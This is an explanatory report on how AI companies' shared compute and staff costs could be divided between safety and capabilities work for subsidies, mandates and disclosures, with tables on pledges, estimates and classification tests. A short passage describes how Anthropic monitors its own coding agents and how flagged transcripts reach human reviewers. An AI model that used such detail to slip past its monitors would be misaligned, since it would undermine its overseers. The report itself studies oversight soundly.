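# Dividing shared compute, staff and infrastructure between AI safety and capabilities work

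## What do safety and capabilities work share, and why must a subsidy divide the cost?

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do both capabilities work and safety work. Capabilities work is research, training and engineering meant to make AI systems able to do more. Safety work is research and engineering meant to make them less likely to cause serious harm, for example by testing whether a model would help someone build a weapon, or by training it not to deceive its users. Both kinds of work use the same chips and start from the same trained models, and often the same people do both.

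A company that pays for all its own compute, staff and infrastructure has little reason to work out how much of the cost goes to safety and how much to capabilities. That changes when a government offers to pay for the safety part through a tax credit or a grant, or requires companies to spend a minimum on it. The government then needs a figure for safety spending, and someone has to decide what share of a shared data center's cost to include. If that share is too large, taxpayers fund work that companies would have done anyway, and if it is too small, the subsidy leaves out resources that safety researchers need.

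### What an AI company pays for

The biggest item is compute, meaning time on specialized chips in large data centers. The usual unit is the GPU-hour, which is one AI chip used for one hour. A company uses this time to run experiments before training, train new models, and answer customers' requests (inference). Safety researchers also need GPU-hours to test and retrain models. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models an AI company in which compute used for safety research can't also be used to serve customers or advance frontier capabilities.

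At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, the same chip may serve paying customers at noon and train a model at midnight. The company uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. It spent years building software that decides which job runs on which chip at which cloud provider, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). It also schedules training around customers' peak hours to save money, according to a source in Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). The cost of a safety experiment therefore depends partly on where the software sends it.

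A base model is a large trained model from which later projects start. After the company trains it once, one team turns it into a product, another teaches it to handle longer programming tasks, and a safety team examines its internal workings or trains it to refuse dangerous requests. Only one job can use a given hour on a chip, but any number of teams can work from copies of the same model without leaving less for the others. A company could therefore, in principle, log each GPU-hour to a single job, but it couldn't record which part of a base model the safety team used, because that team used the whole model.

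Even the cost of a base model is open to argument. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs behind released models. The rest paid for scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work. Epoch AI's $500 million figure also excludes the experimental "derisking" runs that prepare for a large training run. Anyone who charges part of a model's cost to safety work must first decide whether that cost includes only the final training run or also much of the other development spending.

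Some researchers study only how models deceive, and others study only how to train them faster, but the engineers who keep the training software running serve both groups. A single activity can also be dual-purpose, meaning that it serves safety and capabilities at once. Training a model on human ratings so that it follows instructions makes it easier to sell and also less likely to do something its user doesn't want. Part of the labor is now a compute expense, measured in GPU-hours, rather than a salary expense, because AI systems do a growing share of AI research. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 proposal from Anthropic, includes a measure of that share.

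The remaining items are smaller but raise the same difficulty:

- Data pipelines collect and filter the text that models learn from. A filter that removes instructions for making pathogens may sit in the same software as one that removes spam.
- Evaluation tools measure what a model can do. A test of hacking skill gives the capabilities team a progress report and the safety team a warning.
- Security keeps outsiders from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Theft would hand the model to people who might misuse it, and it would also hand a trade secret to competitors.
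- Offices, lawyers, recruiters and payroll serve everyone.

Fairly few costs belong to safety work alone. Examples are the salaries of full-time safety researchers and the fee of an outside firm that attacks a model before release.

### What safety costs, on one invented example

Suppose a company trains a base model for $100 million. Its capabilities team then spends $48 million on chips and salaries to improve the model, and its safety team spends $2 million to test and correct it. How much of the $150 million total is the cost of safety?

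The $2 million is a *direct cost*, which the company can trace to one activity. The $100 million is a *shared cost*, which it incurred for two or more activities together. The *incremental cost* of safety work is the amount it adds to the company's total cost, given everything else the company does. Here that is also $2 million, because the company would have trained the model anyway. The *stand-alone cost* is what safety work would cost if the company did nothing else. That is $102 million if the safety team needs a model of that size, because the company would have to train one for it.

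Direct and incremental cost agree in this case, but they can differ. If the safety team runs its tests at night on leased chips that would otherwise stand idle, the company can trace the hours and price them, but its total bill barely rises.

To divide shared costs, accountants first gather them into a *cost pool*, a group of costs that they divide by a single rule. An AI company might put chip leases, electricity, networking and the technicians' wages into one compute pool. They then choose an *allocation key*, the measure that divides the pool, such as GPU-hours, headcount or revenue. Say the training bill is the pool, and the safety team accounts for 4 percent of the GPU-hours in the later work and 10 percent of the staff. The possible answers look like this, in millions of dollars:

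| Measure | Safety | Capabilities | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental cost | 2 | 48 | 50 |
| Stand-alone cost | 102 | 148 | 250 |
| Direct cost plus training divided by GPU-hours | 6 | 144 | 150 |
| Direct cost plus training divided by headcount | 12 | 138 | 150 |

Only the last two rows add up to what the company actually spent. Incremental costs leave $100 million with no owner, and stand-alone costs count it twice. But the two rows that do add up differ by a factor of two on safety, and nothing about the work itself changed between them. (Whether any key is the correct one is a question with a long literature of its own.)

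A subsidy would have to divide shared costs even if it covered only direct costs, with the government paying a percentage of the $2 million and ignoring the cost of the model. To price the GPU-hours in the $2 million, the company has to spread lease payments, power, repairs and idle time over the hours it used. A company that buys most of its compute in bulk and years ahead has almost no chip costs that belong to a single experiment. Covering only direct costs has some appeal as a cautious rule, but it would also reward a company for buying its safety team a separate cluster, where costs are easy to trace, even if sharing would be cheaper and give the safety researchers better machines.

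### How much money sits in the shared pool

Anthropic disclosed some of its finances in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated October 26, which a company must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the American public. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), the company's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, and its revenue was $16.286 billion. Forlini reports that compute is Anthropic's largest operating expense and that the company has committed to between $542 billion and $567 billion of future compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts compute spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million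 in all of 2023.

In the filing, as Gan quotes it, Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool". Researchers, the developers of new models, customers and the company's own staff all draw on it. The company plans and assesses the pool "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Gan calculates from the financial statements that paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of compute spending in 2025 and 27 percent in the first half of 2026. Everything else therefore accounted for at least 62 percent in 2025 and at least 73 percent, or about $6.5 billion, in the first half of 2026.

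That $6.5 billion covers free users and the company's internal use of its own models as well as research, and it does not separate safety research from capabilities research. Paying customers' use is easy to separate because sales are invoiced, but no comparable records separate safety work from capabilities work. Anthropic has estimated safety's share of its research compute, but from best-effort labels that cover one week. Gan concludes that AI companies do not yet keep the accounts needed to audit a compute rule. This may improve, as Anthropic now lists compute allocation among the measurements it wants the public to be able to follow.

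Compute also outweighs salaries, at least where the figures allow a comparison. Epoch AI broke down total spending at Anthropic and at two Chinese developers, Minimax and Z.ai, which published detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026. The percentages below follow from its dollar figures:

| Share of total spending | Anthropic, 2025 | Minimax, Q1–Q3 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
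|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Inference compute | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | – | 27% | 15% |
| Total spending | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |

Epoch AI estimated the Anthropic column from press reports of projections made near the end of the year, and describes it as somewhat speculative. The estimate has held up reasonably well. It puts inference at 40 percent of Anthropic's compute in 2025, close to the 38 percent ceiling for paying customers that Gan later drew from the filing. Research and development compute is the largest category in all three columns, so a subsidy rule should divide it at least as carefully as researchers' time, which costs less.

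OpenAI spent even more. Its research and development spending rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025, of which $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, as TechSpot reports. For 2026 it has committed to about $50 billion of compute, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Research and development took about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 but about half in 2025, according to Epoch AI estimates that Gan collects, so a fixed percentage written into an agency's rule in 2024 would have been well off a year later. All of these research and development estimates also include some safety work, but they don't show how much.

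### Proposals that would turn the division into money

Two American proposals would offer a tax credit for safety spending. The earlier, *AI Security Tax Incentive*, is a two-page memo of March 2025 from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). It argues that commercial pressure leads companies to put development and deployment ahead of safety, and proposes a 25 percent credit for "qualifying investments" to correct this. A company would have to spend more than its baseline from the previous year, publish its findings (subject to redaction for security) and maintain a public Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers matters such as risk assessment, security and incident response. The credit would expire after ten years.

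Qualifying research falls into eight areas: governance, security, safety, bias and fairness, alignment, transparency, data privacy, and human-AI collaboration. Some of these overlap heavily with ordinary product work. Companies with chatbots, for example, study "effective human-AI interaction", the subject of the last area, for commercial reasons. A broader list lets a company plausibly count more dual-purpose work as qualifying research.

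ARI gives no rule for shared costs. It leaves definitions and eligibility to the Treasury Department and the Internal Revenue Service, which may consult other agencies. The publication requirement would help somewhat, since a company with no findings to show would have trouble claiming anything, but it would not help much in deciding how much a company may claim. A published paper on how a model behaves under attack proves that somebody did the work, but readers cannot tell from it whether the company should claim only the $2 million of testing or also part of the cost of the $100 million model.

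The second proposal comes from *Racing to Safety*, a 2026 article in the SMU Law Review by the legal scholars Eyal-Cohen and Arbel. They claim that for every dollar AI companies spend on safety, they spend tens to hundreds of dollars on making their systems more powerful. They attribute this to a market failure: the companies collect the rewards of powerful AI, while society at large bears the gravest risks. Because direct regulation faces the objection that it would hold back only American firms, they turn to the tax code, which can make safety research profitable without making capabilities research unprofitable. They propose a credit for AI safety research, incentives for consumers who choose secure AI products, and a mechanism that takes tax benefits back from unsafe developers to fund public safety initiatives.

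These parts depend on cost division to different degrees. A consumer incentive applies to a product, so it requires a test of whether the product is secure, and the developer's internal accounts hardly matter. Taking benefits back requires a test of which developers are unsafe. Only the research credit needs a figure for safety spending, and the imbalance between capabilities and safety spending that motivates the plan also makes that figure easy to inflate. If a company spends 50 times as much on capabilities as on safety, it can double its recorded safety spending by reclassifying 2 percent of its capabilities costs as safety. At 100 to 1, it needs to reclassify only 1 percent.

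A spending mandate raises the same problem as a tax credit. Gan cites a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for minimum compute shares for transparent safety research, and a 2024 call by Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A company subject to either rule could comply by doing more safety research or by classifying more of its existing research as safety research. The problem doesn't arise under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies joined in September 2026, because the accord sets no amount of compute for safety research.

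Gan's simulations suggest that identifying dual-purpose work matters for managing risk as well as for accounting. They model a regulator who must fix compute shares before learning how safety research works. In the main case, the regulator's choice could at worst make the probability of catastrophe 5.9 percentage points higher than a fully informed choice would. That gap disappears if the regulator knows in advance whether safety compute also advances capabilities, but knowing whether safety research is weakly productive doesn't reduce it. Gan assumes the scenario's risk figures, so I would not put weight on the exact numbers.

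A tax credit for safety spending could strongly tempt companies to relabel costs they already have. Suppose a company has a compute bill of $10 billion, about what Anthropic spent in the third quarter of 2026, and the government pays a 25 percent credit on new qualified spending, like the one ARI proposes. If the company reclassifies 5 percent of the bill as safety, perhaps by counting part of a training run that it had always booked to capabilities, it can claim $500 million of new qualified spending and receive $125 million, while every chip runs the same jobs as before. A competitor that really did spend another $500 million on safety research would receive the same $125 million and bear the other $375 million itself.

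ARI's baseline would limit this at a company of steady size. If the credit covers only the increase over the previous year, relabeling the same 5 percent a second time earns nothing. At a company whose bill quadruples in a year, the rate that You gives for Anthropic, the same 5 percent grows from $500 million to $2 billion, and the credit on the $1.5 billion increase is $375 million, with no additional research. ARI does not specify whether the Treasury would pay the credit in cash, so a company without taxable profit might have to wait for the money. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026.

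## How much compute do AI companies say they give to safety?

In July 2023 OpenAI promised safety research 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that safety had taken about 6 percent of its research compute during one week in July. These figures measure different things and can't be compared directly. Because OpenAI's promise covers only compute secured by July 2023, the company could keep it in full and still be giving safety less than 1 percent of its compute by late 2026.

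### OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent

OpenAI promised compute for safety work when it launched its Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team was to find ways of controlling superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system smarter than all humans combined. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) quotes the commitment as "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

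The words "secured to date" limit the promise to a share of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, so anything it bought or leased later does not increase the amount promised. People who retell the promise often leave those words out, which makes the amount seem to grow with OpenAI's total compute. The newsletter Tech Brew describes a pledge of "a fifth of its computing power", and the senators who questioned OpenAI in 2024 asked about "20 percent of its computing resources".

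OpenAI and its critics also disagree about who was supposed to receive the compute. When OpenAI introduced Superalignment, it wrote that it was starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort", which sounds like compute for the team. In a longer statement, OpenAI dedicated the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", called the team its "chief basic research bet" and said that many other teams would contribute. In its 2024 reply to the senators, OpenAI wrote that the commitment was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company".

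The longer statement supports OpenAI on one point, since it did foresee a role for other teams. But the reply to the senators also widened the purpose, from superintelligence alignment to AI safety in general. That category could include training today's chatbots to refuse harmful requests, which OpenAI has to do anyway in order to sell them. On the wider reading the company might meet much of its commitment with work already in its budget. (Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has since used a looser term still. He told the New Yorker that OpenAI would run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", according to Tech Brew.)

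OpenAI also didn't tell the team how it would calculate the 20 percent. One of Kahn's sources said it could have meant 20 percent each year for four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 to 2 percent for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

The total compute promised differs by a factor of four across these readings, and as OpenAI's fleet grows, each amount becomes a smaller share of it. The table shows what fraction of the fleet safety would get each year if OpenAI kept its promise exactly, assuming that the fleet triples every July. This is in line with You's estimate that OpenAI's compute spending grows about threefold a year. The compute OpenAI had secured in July 2023 is set at 100 units.

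| Year from July | Fleet, in units | 20 units every year | 5 units every year | 1 unit for three years, then 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | 100 | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| 2024–25 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| 2025–26 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 2026–27 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| All four years | 4,000 | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Even on the most generous reading, the 20 percent pledge comes to 2 percent of the compute OpenAI would have over the four years. The growth rate is rough because it measures money, not chips. A dollar buys more computation each year as chips improve, which would make the shares fall faster. But if "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, the promised amount was larger than the table assumes. In either case, the shares clearly fall over time. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute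 at the end of 2025 and a smaller share a year earlier, so OpenAI's compute has been growing faster than the world's.

A law could easily repeat this mistake by requiring each company to reserve 20 percent of the compute it held on the day of enactment. That requirement would be heavy in the first year, but as companies' total compute grew, it would become close to meaningless by the fourth.

### What the Superalignment team received

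The team lasted ten months. OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike left, and moved its remaining members to other work. Kahn spoke to about six people who knew the team's work, and all said it never received close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It got a far smaller amount in the company's regular compute budget, which OpenAI revises every quarter. Researchers who need more between revisions can ask for "flex" compute, but Kahn's sources said OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests for it.

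The sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Five sources said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members tried to remove Altman, but another said the team had been short of compute from the start. Leike supported the main claim under his own name, writing after he resigned that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". It seems fairly safe to conclude that the team got much less than a fifth.

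It is harder to establish how much less the team received. In 2026 the New Yorker reported that it had received around 1 to 2 percent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew's summary. The amount this represents depends on the total used. If the total is the July 2023 stock, the team got less than half of what was due even under the 5-percent-a-year reading. If the total is everything OpenAI was running by the spring of 2024, the team may have got more. With smooth threefold growth, the fleet would have reached about 250 units by May 2024, and 2 percent of that is 5 units. That matches the amount due under the 5-percent-a-year reading, but is only a quarter of the 20 units that most people probably had in mind.

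Old hardware, by contrast, can make the safety share look larger than it is. An hour on an A100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2020, gives roughly a third of the training computation of an hour on its successor, the H100. If a safety team has 2 percent of a company's GPU-hours, all on A100s, and everyone else uses H100s, the team gets about 0.7 percent of the computation. A company that reports safety compute in plain GPU-hours can therefore raise the reported share by assigning its safety researchers to older machines that other teams don't want.

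None of this settles whether OpenAI has broken its promise. The four years run until July 2027, and OpenAI told the senators in 2024 that it continued to uphold the commitment. To check that, an outsider would need to know how much compute the whole company uses for safety, under a definition of safety that OpenAI had fixed in advance. At most, the reports about Superalignment show that the team OpenAI created for this research did not get the compute that its launch appeared to promise.

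### Anthropic's estimate of 6 percent

Anthropic's figure is for compute it had already used. The company published the estimate on September 17, 2026, in its proposal for measuring the pace of AI development, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading AI developers to slow down together. Anthropic said it included compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Companies that agreed to slow down might, for example, reserve some compute for safety work or limit how much their AI research agents could use.

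An estimated 6 percent or so of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development from July 13 to 20, 2026 went to safety research. That figure leaves out the chips that served customers, so safety's share of all the company's compute was lower. If research took 60 percent of all compute, as Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 imply, safety research would have taken about 3.6 percent.

Safety's 6 percent would have cost about $390 million in the first half of 2026, assuming that the July week was typical and that research received all of the $6.5 billion left, by Gan's calculation, after subtracting use by paying customers. Each further percentage point would add $65 million.

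Anthropic describes the 6 percent as conservative, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). The figure excludes work that improves both capabilities and safety, and the compute that runs the company's safety classifiers, which screen for misuse.

Leaving out the classifiers is reasonable in an estimate of research, because a classifier in daily use screens traffic and the compute it uses grows with the number of customers. Excluding dual-purpose work matters more for a subsidy. It means that the other 94 percent mixes research that only makes models more capable with research that also makes them safer, in unknown proportions. The 6 percent is best understood as a minimum, and the estimate gives no maximum.

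Some safety work is neither research nor customer service. Anthropic, for example, monitors its own AI agents as they write code and run experiments. IT之家 reports that the company analyzed more than a billion decisions by these agents in August 2026, and that a system of monitors flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer. This surely makes an accident less likely. But a company needs more monitoring as it hands more capabilities research to AI agents, so a subsidy for monitoring would pay the most to whichever company automated fastest.

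Reports of the estimate differ on what a second number, 12 percent, measures. According to IT之家, about 12 percent of the compute used for AI research done by AI systems went to safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* instead gives 12 percent as the share of research compute that went to AI-driven research of every kind. If IT之家 is right, AI systems spent twice as large a share of their research compute on safety as the company did overall. They also can't have used more than half of the company's research compute, because their safety work alone would then have exceeded the 6 percent total. The reports agree on the 6 percent, so it is the better figure to quote for Anthropic's safety share.

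### Why a small share of compute might be enough

Anthropic cautions that its estimated share of compute doesn't measure its overall effort on safety, because safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models. This is plausible, since a researcher studying why a model gives deceptive answers can work for months on copies of a model the company has already trained, while one large training run can occupy many chips for weeks.

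A low share could mean that safety researchers have all the chips they can use, or that the company keeps refusing their requests. According to one of Kahn's sources, a lack of compute held back the Superalignment team's more ambitious ideas, although the team published experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. To tell the two explanations apart, a regulator would have to ask how much compute each team requested and how much it received. OpenAI's quarterly budgets and flex requests suggest that such records exist in at least some form.

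A company could look far more committed to safety if it reported headcount instead of compute. Suppose a safety researcher uses a third as much compute as a capabilities researcher. If safety takes 6 percent of research compute, safety researchers make up about 16 percent of the research staff.

Superalignment would have reversed that pattern if OpenAI had delivered the compute. The team had about 25 members when the company disbanded it. If OpenAI had 1,000 employees, the team would have been 2.5 percent of the staff, and a fifth of the compute would have given each member eight times the company average. But the 25 don't include safety researchers on other teams. Kahn notes that at least six of those researchers had left the company in the preceding months.

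Targets for safety also come in different units. Bengio and colleagues called for a third of research budgets to go to safety, and those budgets pay for people as well as chips. Anthropic's 6 percent of compute falls well short of a third, but safety's share of its research spending could be noticeably higher if its safety teams are large and use few chips.

### The choices behind any safety share

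A rule requiring companies to report "the percentage of compute used for safety" would let them choose the unit, the time period, the total to divide by and how to count dual-purpose work.

A regulator could measure compute in GPU-hours, which are easy to log but treat old and new chips alike. It could convert them into H100-equivalents, which state each chip's output as a number of Nvidia H100s. It could also use dollars, since an old chip usually costs less to rent, but then safety's measured share would depend partly on what the company paid under each lease.

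The length of the reporting period can distort safety's share of compute in two ways. Over a short period, the share moves with the training schedule. Suppose safety uses 6 units of research compute in a week and capabilities work uses 94. If a training run using 40 of those 94 units ends and its chips switch to serving customers, safety's share of research compute rises from 6 to 10 percent, although safety still uses only 6 units. A company that could choose which week to report would choose that one. Over a period as long as OpenAI's four years, a company can put off most of the safety work until the end, as in the last column of the table above. A full year with quarterly figures would probably avoid the worst of both problems.

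Outsiders often can't work out an AI company's total compute. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had between about 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The range is wide because it isn't clear how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and other uses. If a safety team there had 50,000 H100-equivalents, its share would be 5 percent at the low end of that range and 2 percent at the high end.

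Even with complete records, a company has several totals to choose from. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly publish how they use their compute, and they give an example for an imaginary company. Customers account for 21 percent of its compute, classifiers that check for misuse for 4 percent, and capabilities research for 64 percent. Another 4 percent goes to research that does little or nothing for capabilities, and 7 percent is idle. If all of that non-capabilities research is safety research, the same company can report any of these shares:

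| What the company counts as safety | What it divides by | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Non-capabilities research | All compute | 4% |
| Non-capabilities research | All research compute | 6% |
| The same, plus misuse classifiers | All compute | 8% |
| The same, plus misuse classifiers | Research and classifier compute | 11% |
| The same, plus classifiers and a tenth of capabilities research | Research and classifier compute | 20% |

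The last row shows the safety share if a tenth of what Dean and Larsen class as capabilities research is dual-purpose and the company counts all of that tenth as safety. Counting it this way raises the share from 11 to 20 percent, more than any other step in the table.

Dean and Larsen count dual-purpose work as capabilities because they want to measure a slowdown, and a company could otherwise keep improving its models under the name of safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026) are similarly strict in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*. They would rather class some harmless work as capabilities than let work that speeds up AI progress pass as something else. A tax authority would also have reason to be strict, because it would pay for every job that a company wrongly classed as safety. But strictness has a drawback for a subsidy that it doesn't have for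 a slowdown. A company that found a safer way to train its main models would get no subsidy if the method also made them more capable, while a rival could collect the full credit for a safety project that never touched a product.

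## How can a computing job be classed as safety or capabilities?

Strict and generous rules both need a record of what each chip was doing. Dean and Larsen, who want to slow AI development by moving compute away from capabilities research, give the most detailed plan for producing one. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors, by a year. Companies would accept such a cap only if they could check that their rivals complied, so much of the plan concerns records and audits. A tax authority could use the same records when paying for safety research, whether or not it wanted a slowdown. Dean and Larsen published in a hurry and say they are not very confident in any given detail.

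### Logging every job

The plan begins with a database that accounts for every GPU-hour a company uses. Each entry covers one job, which Dean and Larsen call a workload, and gives the chip type and the time. The other details depend on the kind of job:

| Kind of job | What else the company records |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner, code and datasets, the AI agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents that the job started |
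| Serving customers | Customer account, model, amount of text, transcript if the company may keep it, and whether the text feeds into training |
| Internal use of models | Internal account, model, amount of text, transcript if the company may keep it, whether the text feeds into training, and any AI research jobs launched |
| Monitoring | Owner, model, amount of text, transcript if the company may keep it, and the jobs under watch |

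The links between jobs become more important as AI agents do more of the research. Suppose a safety researcher asks an agent to try 40 versions of an experiment. The database records the agent's own computation as internal use of a model and the 40 trials as research jobs. The links let a reviewer trace all 41 entries back to one safety project, including the agent's own work, which could otherwise look like any other use of a coding assistant.

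Even a complete database entry may not show what a job is for. Dean and Larsen's sample database includes a research job of 12,400 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, with a code file named "evals.py" and a dataset named "rl-envs-v2". The file name suggests an evaluation, and the dataset name suggests practice tasks for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. The job could be a safety test, a progress check for the capabilities team, or both. A reviewer would have to read the code or ask the job's owner.

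The company then converts all its GPU-hours to one unit, such as H100-equivalents, and publishes the conversion ratios. If it rates a GB200 at 2.5 H100s, the 12,400 GB200-hours become 31,000 H100-equivalent hours. An outsider who thinks the right ratio is 3 can redo the calculation.

Next, AI systems and human reviewers sort the jobs into capabilities and everything else. Dean and Larsen class a job as capabilities if it has "any positive capabilities effects". Their main examples are experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and using existing models for any of these. So a job that filters out instructions for making pathogens could well count as capabilities if it also cleans the rest of the training data.

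Their wording is looser elsewhere. They describe non-capabilities research as having "minimal" capabilities effects, and they class a company's internal use of its models as safety if it has no "significant" capabilities effects. They say the exact definition matters little as long as a company can't get large capability gains from compute outside the capabilities category. That is reasonable for a slowdown, where small gains from that compute do little harm. If a tax credit depended on the definition, companies and the tax authority would argue over whether the law meant "any", "minimal" or "significant".

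Last, the company estimates its idle compute, which includes spare chips kept in case others fail, machines that are down, and new racks not yet in use.

### What the company would publish

Dean and Larsen's imaginary company would publish these figures before and after it moves compute away from capabilities research:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
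| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Non-capabilities research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

If all the non-capabilities research is for safety, safety takes 5.9 percent of research compute before the change. The compute in the second row of the table has two uses. When a company trains its next model on customers' conversations, the chips that produced those conversations have both served the customers and made training data. Dean and Larsen add this 2 percent to capabilities research, for a total of 66 percent. Counting it as research compute lowers safety's share of research from 5.9 to 5.7 percent.

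After the change, non-capabilities research uses less than three times as much compute as before, but its share of research compute rises sixfold, from 5.9 to about 37 percent. Most of the rise comes from the cut in capabilities research. The company would now comply with a rule reserving a third of research compute for safety. A government that wants more safety research, not just less capabilities research, should look at the amount of safety compute as well as its share.

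A subsidy for safety work also requires a safety label, which this disclosure lacks. Dean and Larsen separate capabilities research from everything else, but the rest may not be about safety. Westover and Sheffield have separate categories for "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development", which can both fall outside capabilities. For example, fitting a model to one customer's filing system would hardly speed up AI progress, but nobody would want to pay a safety credit for it. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, gives an example closer to what a tax authority needs, with separate classes for AI research, safety research and serving customers.

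Dean and Larsen suggest that companies publish their figures every two weeks, which would stop them from choosing a flattering week. Each report would explain the method, list the discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and estimate the error rate. It would also describe perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, which the company would choose at random, with each project's odds proportional to the compute it uses.

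These descriptions would be particularly useful for a subsidy, because they cover the work that a company might claim for. If wrongly labeled projects use 10 percent of the compute in the non-capabilities category, a sample of 30 has a 96 percent chance of including at least one. If they use 1 percent, the chance is 26 percent for one report and grows over a year of reports. A reader still has to recognize the mistake from a short description that the company wrote.

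To discourage false reports, Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosure in the safety framework that large AI developers publish under SB 53, a California law. They would later move it into financial disclosures or another channel with real liability. They expect executives would then check their figures more carefully, for fear of signing something false.

An outside auditor would verify each report. Lifland divides the auditor's job into checking that the visible compute is allocated as claimed and checking that the company has no hidden compute. Hidden compute seriously threatens a slowdown, because a company could use it for forbidden work. It matters less for a subsidy, because a company has to show the work it wants the government to pay for. A credit for increases over last year's spending would be an exception, because a company could gain by leaving safety work out of the earlier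 year's report. Auditors may soon get some of the access they need. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organizations monitor its compute allocation, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessors.

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic audit method would be reliable if a company were under strong pressure to misreport, but they argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, the audit would be accurate enough for a regulator who wants to know whether capabilities research takes 64 or 19 percent. A tax authority that pays for non-capabilities research would need a more accurate audit, because that research takes only 4 percent of compute, which is less than the possible error.

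### Four tests on the same three jobs

Suppose the records are complete and honest. The reviewer still needs a test for deciding which jobs are safety work, and there are at least four candidates:

- **Sole purpose:** a job counts as safety only if the company ran it for no other reason.
- **Main purpose:** the whole job counts if safety was the main reason for running it.
- **Percentage split:** someone estimates how much of the job was for safety, and only that part counts.
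- **Any capabilities benefit:** a job does not count if it helps capabilities at all, whatever the reason for running it.

The last test is Dean and Larsen's. Anthropic excluded dual-purpose work from its 6 percent estimate, which has a similar effect. Research tax credit rules already include versions of some of the other tests.

A hypothetical company runs three computing jobs. The first is an interpretability run of 1,000 GPU-hours, in which researchers record what happens inside a model as it answers questions and look for patterns that accompany deceptive answers. The second is a human-feedback job of 10,000 GPU-hours, which adjusts a model toward the answers people preferred when they compared pairs. The third is a dangerous-capability evaluation of 2,000 GPU-hours, in which a model attempts hacking exercises so the company can judge how much the model would help a criminal. The capabilities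 team also reads the scores from this evaluation.

For the percentage split, assume that a reviewer puts safety's part at 90 percent of the interpretability run, 30 percent of the human-feedback job and 80 percent of the evaluation. These are the GPU-hours that would count as safety:

| Test | Interpretability | Human feedback | Evaluation | Total | Share of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sole purpose | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 8% |
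| Main purpose, if feedback training is mainly to make the model useful | 1,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 23% |
| Main purpose, if feedback training is mainly for safety | 1,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 13,000 | 100% |
| Percentage split | 900 | 3,000 | 1,600 | 5,500 | 42% |
| Any capabilities benefit | 0 or 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 or 1,000 | 0% or 8% |

The safety share can range from 0% to 100%, depending on how the three jobs are classed. Most of that range comes from the human-feedback job, which is the largest. People would also argue about that job most, since the same training teaches a model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them.

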